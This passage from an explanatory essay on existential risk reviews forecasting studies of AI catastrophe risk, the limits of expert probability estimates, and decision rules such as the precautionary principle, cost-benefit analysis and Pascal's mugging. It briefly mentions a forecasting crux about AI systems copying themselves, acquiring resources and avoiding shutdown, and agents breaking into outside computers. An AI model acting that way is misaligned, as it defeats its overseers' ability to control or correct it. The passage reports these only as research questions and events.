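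In both groups, the typical member did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same in 2005. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical member's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. Such rules would also predict no extinction every year, and would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

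The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of any long-term risk. The result therefore supports neither the claim that better forecasters worry less nor the claim that the people who understood AI progress best worry most. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

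### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller experiment to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

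The participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had causes outside the project, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

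Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also found that the groups agreed about much of the future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would follow:

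- how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people at everything;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether it would remain difficult for such a system to kill everyone;
- how well society would respond.

The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. These outcomes were broader than extinction alone and included a lasting fall in human wellbeing.

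The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 are relevant, but a break-in is only part of what the question covers.

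The expected change is so small partly because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower an estimate on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a crux will turn out to be true. If it does, the estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, the average is still 25%. The answer could therefore change this person's estimate substantially, even though they expect no change on average.

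The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that large mammals often died out when humans arrived on a continent. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no one has enough similar cases to say which is better. That may be why eight weeks of arguing made so little difference. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations.

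### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on catastrophic risks. They found that 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on individual opinion unsupported by a specific model, data or analytical argument. They rated such opinions low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty, though researchers find them easy to produce.

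More mathematics did not always make estimates more reliable. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they made different assumptions about laboratory accidents and safety. Beard and colleagues preferred more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. This can expose bad arguments, but it adds no evidence beyond what the experts already have.

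In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgement. Insurers have past cases and astronomers have a theory of asteroid orbits, but people estimating AI risk have only their judgement. They also argued that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can judge very small probabilities.

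A forecaster can overstate small risks a hundredfold and still seem accurate. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events that really have a 1 in 10,000 chance, probably none will happen, and the forecaster will look almost perfect. Rejecting the 1% figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent questions without a single event. No tournament has posed 300 questions about dangers like extinction and recorded the outcomes.

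This is a strong case against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is low. The same lack of evidence makes a confident figure of one in a million just as hard to defend. Governments cannot avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because a decision to do nothing also depends on a view of how likely the danger is.

Not every decision needs a precise figure. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish between using estimates to predict a disaster, to rank several dangers and to get people to agree on what to work on. Ranking requires only that one danger is clearly more likely than another. They also warn against using a number for a purpose it wasn't made for. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance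 of extinction, or 9.5% over a century, to help decide how much to discount the future. Citing this as a finding would be a mistake, because it was an assumption in an economic model.

An honest range can be very wide. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%. If those rates continued for a century, the chance of at least one war would be between 0.1% and more than 99.9%. Rowe and Beard argue that even a range this wide is useful, because such a high upper limit is itself a reason to pay attention. That is fair as long as researchers have some evidence for the upper limit and have not simply failed to rule it out.

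Several sceptics in the 2023 experiment also thought the exact probability mattered less than the disagreement over it suggested. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. That is probably right for cheap precautions, such as testing AI systems before release. It is much less obvious for expensive measures, because the expected loss is 25 times as large at 25% as at 1%.

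## Who bears the burden of proof when the stakes are extreme

People who agree on how likely a disaster is can still disagree about whether to stop a technology that might cause it. They also need to agree on whether those who want to use the technology or those who want to restrict it must produce evidence, and how much is enough. Writers on risk have proposed several rules for this, and four bear directly on Joy's dispute with his critics.

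Suppose a company has engineered a microbe that removes arsenic from drinking water. The microbe would save 200,000 lives over the next twenty years but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction. Everyone accepts both numbers, and nobody can reduce the risk without losing the benefit. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives.

### The precautionary principle

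The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a well-known example of each. The weak example is the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong example is the Wingspread Statement, agreed in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

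Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, note that people who take no precautions at all comply with the Rio wording as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. A regulator could therefore approve the microbe on the ground that 200,000 lives matter more than the risk. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would have to show that the microbe was safe. It would have to meet some standard of proof, though not absolute certainty, which is a common misreading. The statement doesn't set that standard, so it leaves open whether 1 in 100,000 is good enough.

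Putting the burden of proof on the company does have a practical advantage, because it gives the company a reason to find out whether its product is safe. If regulators treat a product as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to investigate.

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that every version of the principle has three parts, which Turner and Hartzell describe as a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy. Manson then built a "catastrophe principle", in which the damage is a catastrophe and the only knowledge required is that the catastrophe is possible. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that there might instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly,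 the microbe might cause extinction, but so might a ban, for example if the abandoned research would have led to a cure for a future plague. The catastrophe principle therefore requires people both to ban the microbe and not to ban it.

In his paper, Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing assemblers without adequate controls, and this would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, other countries should be ready to use force against it before it attacked anyone. He wanted them to try persuasion first and use no more force than necessary. But attacking a country that has advanced weapons could itself start a catastrophic war.

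Requiring some evidence of each danger rules out the far-fetched ones. In the invented case, there is an agreed estimate for the microbe but no evidence for the story about the ban, so the two no longer cancel out. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a regulator demands before acting, the less useful the principle is when the science is uncertain, which is the situation it was meant for.

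The law professor Cass Sunstein objected more broadly in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form is paralysing, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. Approving the microbe risks extinction, but rejecting it leaves 200,000 people to die of arsenic poisoning. He thought people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign, so deaths from natural arsenic may trouble them less than deaths from an engineered organism. He repeated the charge at book length in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and called the principle incoherent.

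The paralysis depends on treating all risks alike. A principle that applied only to extinction would not forbid both options, since arsenic in wells cannot kill everyone. Sunstein accepted that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense, and in *Laws of Fear* he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst dangers when nobody can estimate their probability.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a similarly narrow version, based on a rule called maximin. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken by itself it is far too cautious. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, even if the 15 is 99% certain. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy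 sets out:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

The microbe fails the first condition, because everyone knows the probability, and surely the second too, because 200,000 lives are not a minor gain, so Gardiner's version gives no reason to ban it. Gray goo fits better, since nobody in 2000 could put a reliable probability on it. But anyone who hoped that nanotechnology would cure cancer cared a great deal about the gains, and Smalley would have denied that gray goo was realistic. So even under this careful version, people have to settle part of the argument about evidence before they can act.

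### More's proactionary principle

Max More, who had called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy, argued in *The Proactionary Principle* that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. He thought people should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, count the benefits that a ban would sacrifice, and consider restricting an activity only if its possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". More drew on a 2004 meeting at which Kurzweil and Freitas were among the keynote participants.

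These terms allow the company to release its microbe, because arsenic is a known threat and most people would not call 1 in 100,000 a significant probability. However, "significant" is about as vague as anything in the Wingspread Statement. Requiring both probability and severity also works badly here, since a regulator would dismiss the risk as improbable without considering how bad extinction would be. More also asked for measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", which would count against release, because no harm is greater than extinction.

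More was right that precaution can harm people. He argued that wide use of the precautionary principle in the past would have denied people chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. Early users of X-rays did suffer burns and cancers, and later users learned from this to use shielding. This is what More meant by learning by acting, but Bostrom's objection to trial and error applies to it, because people can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised text, added that decision makers should set a date for reconsidering each decision, which is a good safeguard against a mistaken ban.

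### Posner's price for extinction

Cost-benefit analysis gives neither side the burden of proof. An analyst puts a price on the possible harms and benefits, multiplies each by its probability, and compares the totals. In *Catastrophe*, Posner applied this method to asteroid impacts, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism (Parson 2007, *The Big One*), and concluded that all four deserved more attention than they were getting.

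Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered a very conservative figure. That is $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive. Economists usually put a much higher value on a life. They infer it from how much people accept or pay for small changes in risk, as The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?* explains. If workers each want an extra $700 a year to take on a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them receive $7 million in total for one expected death. The median for American workers was roughly $7 million in a 2003 review by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, whose work Posner drew on.

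Posner doubted that such a price applies to very small risks. Most people would want an enormous sum to play Russian roulette, but they might ask for nothing to accept a risk too small for them to grasp. This is a plausible description of behaviour but a poor reason to put a low value on lives, because people who ignore a risk they can't imagine have not shown that they find it acceptable.

The Harvard Crimson calculated that a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster at the Brookhaven collider over ten years means 600 expected deaths among six billion people. Kent had made the same kind of calculation from a lower bound. The table shows how the expected loss of life changes with the assumptions. Its last row uses Kent's figure of 10^17 people over the Earth's habitable future.

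| Cost of extinction | Expected cost at 1 in 10 million | Expected cost at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's $600 trillion | $60 million | $600,000 |
| $7 million for each person alive | $4.2 billion | $42 million |
| $7 million for each present and future person | $70 quadrillion | $700 trillion |

The collider cost about $2 billion. On Posner's valuation, a 1 in 10 million risk adds only 3% to that cost. If each life is valued at $7 million, the same risk more than triples the cost, and if future people count equally, no discovery in physics could justify the risk. The analyst also has to invent a value for the discoveries, because knowledge of the early universe has no market price. These choices determine the result, although cost-benefit analysis has the merit of making them visible.

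The microbe is an easier case because lives are at stake on both sides, so the comparison doesn't require a monetary value for a life. If only people alive today count, the 200,000 lives saved outweigh the 80,000 expected deaths, and the company may go ahead. Counting just two future generations of the same size raises the expected loss to 240,000 lives and reverses the decision. Discounting future deaths can reverse it again, because at 3% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than one two-millionth of a death today.

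Posner also suggested running the calculation backwards, from spending to probability. If a government would spend at most $6 million a year to remove a threat that would cost $600 trillion, it is acting as though the threat had a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. People who refuse to estimate a probability can then at least say whether they believe that figure.

The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains that choosing which catastrophes to avert is not straightforward when there are several. A society might willingly give up 20% of its income to remove any one of five threats, but doing so for all five would leave it with only a third. It therefore cannot decide on each threat separately.

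### Maxipok and Matheny's asteroid

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule that people should maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The 200,000 lives count only if saving them affects humanity's long-term prospects. Releasing the microbe makes an okay outcome less likely by 1 in 100,000, so Maxipok counts against it. But if clean water also lowered the chance of a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2 in 100,000, the rule would favour release. Unlike Manson's catastrophe principle, Maxipok compares the probabilities on both sides, so it does not contradict itself. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims besides preventing existential disaster.

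Bostrom distinguished his rule from maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case outcome. Extinction is possible whatever anyone does, because a bubble of vacuum decay from a distant galaxy could arrive at any moment. All options therefore have the same worst outcome, and maximin favours whichever is most pleasant if extinction is imminent. Bostrom joked that everyone should then start partying. In the microbe example, maximin would favour releasing the microbe and enjoying the clean water. Gardiner would presumably answer that vacuum decay is not a realistic outcome, which shows how heavily his position depends on his fourth condition.

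Jason Matheny put numbers on the value of the future in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), using asteroids as his example. He supposed that a $20 billion defence system would halve a 1 in a million chance of extinction over a century, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion:

0.5 × 10^−6 × 1.6 million years × 10 billion people = 8 billion life-years

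The cost is $2.50 for each year of life saved, while American health programmes often pay more than $100,000. This result doesn't depend entirely on the distant future, since the cost would still be only $4,000 if humanity had just a thousand years ahead of it.

On Matheny's assumptions, though, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 billion life-years. If each person the microbe saves would live another 50 years, the benefit is 10 million life-years. To show that the benefit exceeds the expected loss, the company would have to show that the risk is below 1 in 1.6 billion. Almost no safety argument is reliable enough to establish that, as Ord and colleagues showed for colliders. Counting the whole future at full value can therefore impose a heavier burden of proof than anything in the Wingspread Statement.

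### When tiny probabilities take over

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. The threat is almost certainly false, but someone who simply multiplies probabilities by losses seems to have to pay, because the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward the next day. The mugger can always raise the reward to offset the low probability Pascal gives to the promise.

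One answer is that the probability should fall as the claim grows, since a stranger who says he can kill a trillion people is less believable than one who says he can kill ten. This works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, and nobody has shown that it must. Another answer, which repeats Manson's objection, is that the stranger might do the opposite of what he says. This works only if the two possibilities are almost equally likely, because any difference in probability is multiplied by the same enormous number.

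The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which he described in his "dismal theorem" on climate change, published in 2009. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 2 units, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If the probabilities fell to a quarter each time instead of a half, the total would stay finite. Weitzman argued that people have too little data on extreme warming to rule out a fat tail, and that under standard economic assumptions they should then be willing to give up an unlimited share of their present consumption to avoid such warming.

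William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on special assumptions, including that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the analyst puts a finite price on the end of civilisation, as Posner did, the infinity disappears. But the answer then depends on that price, and Weitzman acknowledged that this makes the analysis much less objective than it looks.

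Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argued in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every rule for weighing tiny probabilities of enormous value has a serious drawback. In a version of their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is 0.999^50,000, which is less than one in a billion trillion.

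There are three possible responses:

- The person can accept every swap and give up a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless.
- The person can refuse at some point. There must then be a stage at which no gain, however large, would make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. They call this timid.
- The person can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Their preferences then no longer form a consistent ranking.

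Most people would probably choose to be timid, for example by ignoring every probability below some threshold. But a regulator that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 would let the company release its microbe. It would also let 5,000 companies release similar products, and the chance that at least one caused extinction would be about 5%. The threshold would have to apply to the combined risk of all these decisions, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

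None of this applies to a risk of 1% or more. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that. A 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million people who are alive now, so the case for acting doesn't depend on magic powers, infinite losses or even future generations. A higher estimate is also less fragile in one respect because, as Ord and colleagues point out, an allowance for error that doubles a probability from 0.001% to 0.002% would raise one of 10% only to 10.001%. Critics of Bostrom's 25% estimate should therefore challenge its grounds, which are weak, rather than call it a case of Pascal's mugging.

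The objection can still apply to what one person does about a large risk. A donor whose gift removes a billionth of a 1% risk has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Governments and the developers of a dangerous technology can hope to reduce the risk by much more.

### How much the future is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked the calculations at a different point, the size of the future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he started with a simple model in which humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century and each century it survives has the same value. The expected number of further centuries is then:

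(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is 4. Removing only this century's risk guarantees survival to the next and raises the expected number to 1 + 4 = 5. At a risk of 1% per century, it rises from 99 to 100. Either way, the gain is one century. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but far less than the millions of years in Matheny's calculation. If the risk stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so there is less to save.

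Thorstad argued in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that writers who count on a vast future often forget how low existential risk must stay for that future to happen. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk could be no more than about 1 in 700,000 per century. He also criticised them for assuming that the population will stay near the largest number the environment can support, although birth rates have been falling.

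These are good objections to the largest numbers, and Matheny's estimate for asteroid defence shows how much difference they make. With a constant risk of 1% per century from all other causes, humanity can expect about 10,000 more years instead of 1.6 million, and the cost of the defence rises from $2.50 to $400 per life-year. At a risk of 20% per century, the cost is $10,000. Thorstad's argument makes asteroid defence up to 4,000 times less cost-effective, but it still costs less per life-year than much hospital care.

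The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Many people who worry about extinction believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which wiser institutions or settlements in space will make it much safer. If the risk drops far enough, surviving this century is again worth millions of years. Thorstad answered that the drop would have to be very large and come soon, and that nobody had given good reasons to expect both. William MacAskill suggested a possible mechanism in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argued that advanced AI could let institutions preserve their aims for an extremely long time. Such institutions might keep the risk low, but they might also make a bad society permanent, which Bostrom would count as an existential disaster.

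Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman avoided the question in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, published in 2025 in a collection that Thorstad co-edited. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do, even if it counts only the lives of citizens alive today. Their argument works only if the risk is fairly high and the spending reduces it noticeably. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, however long humanity's future turned out to be.
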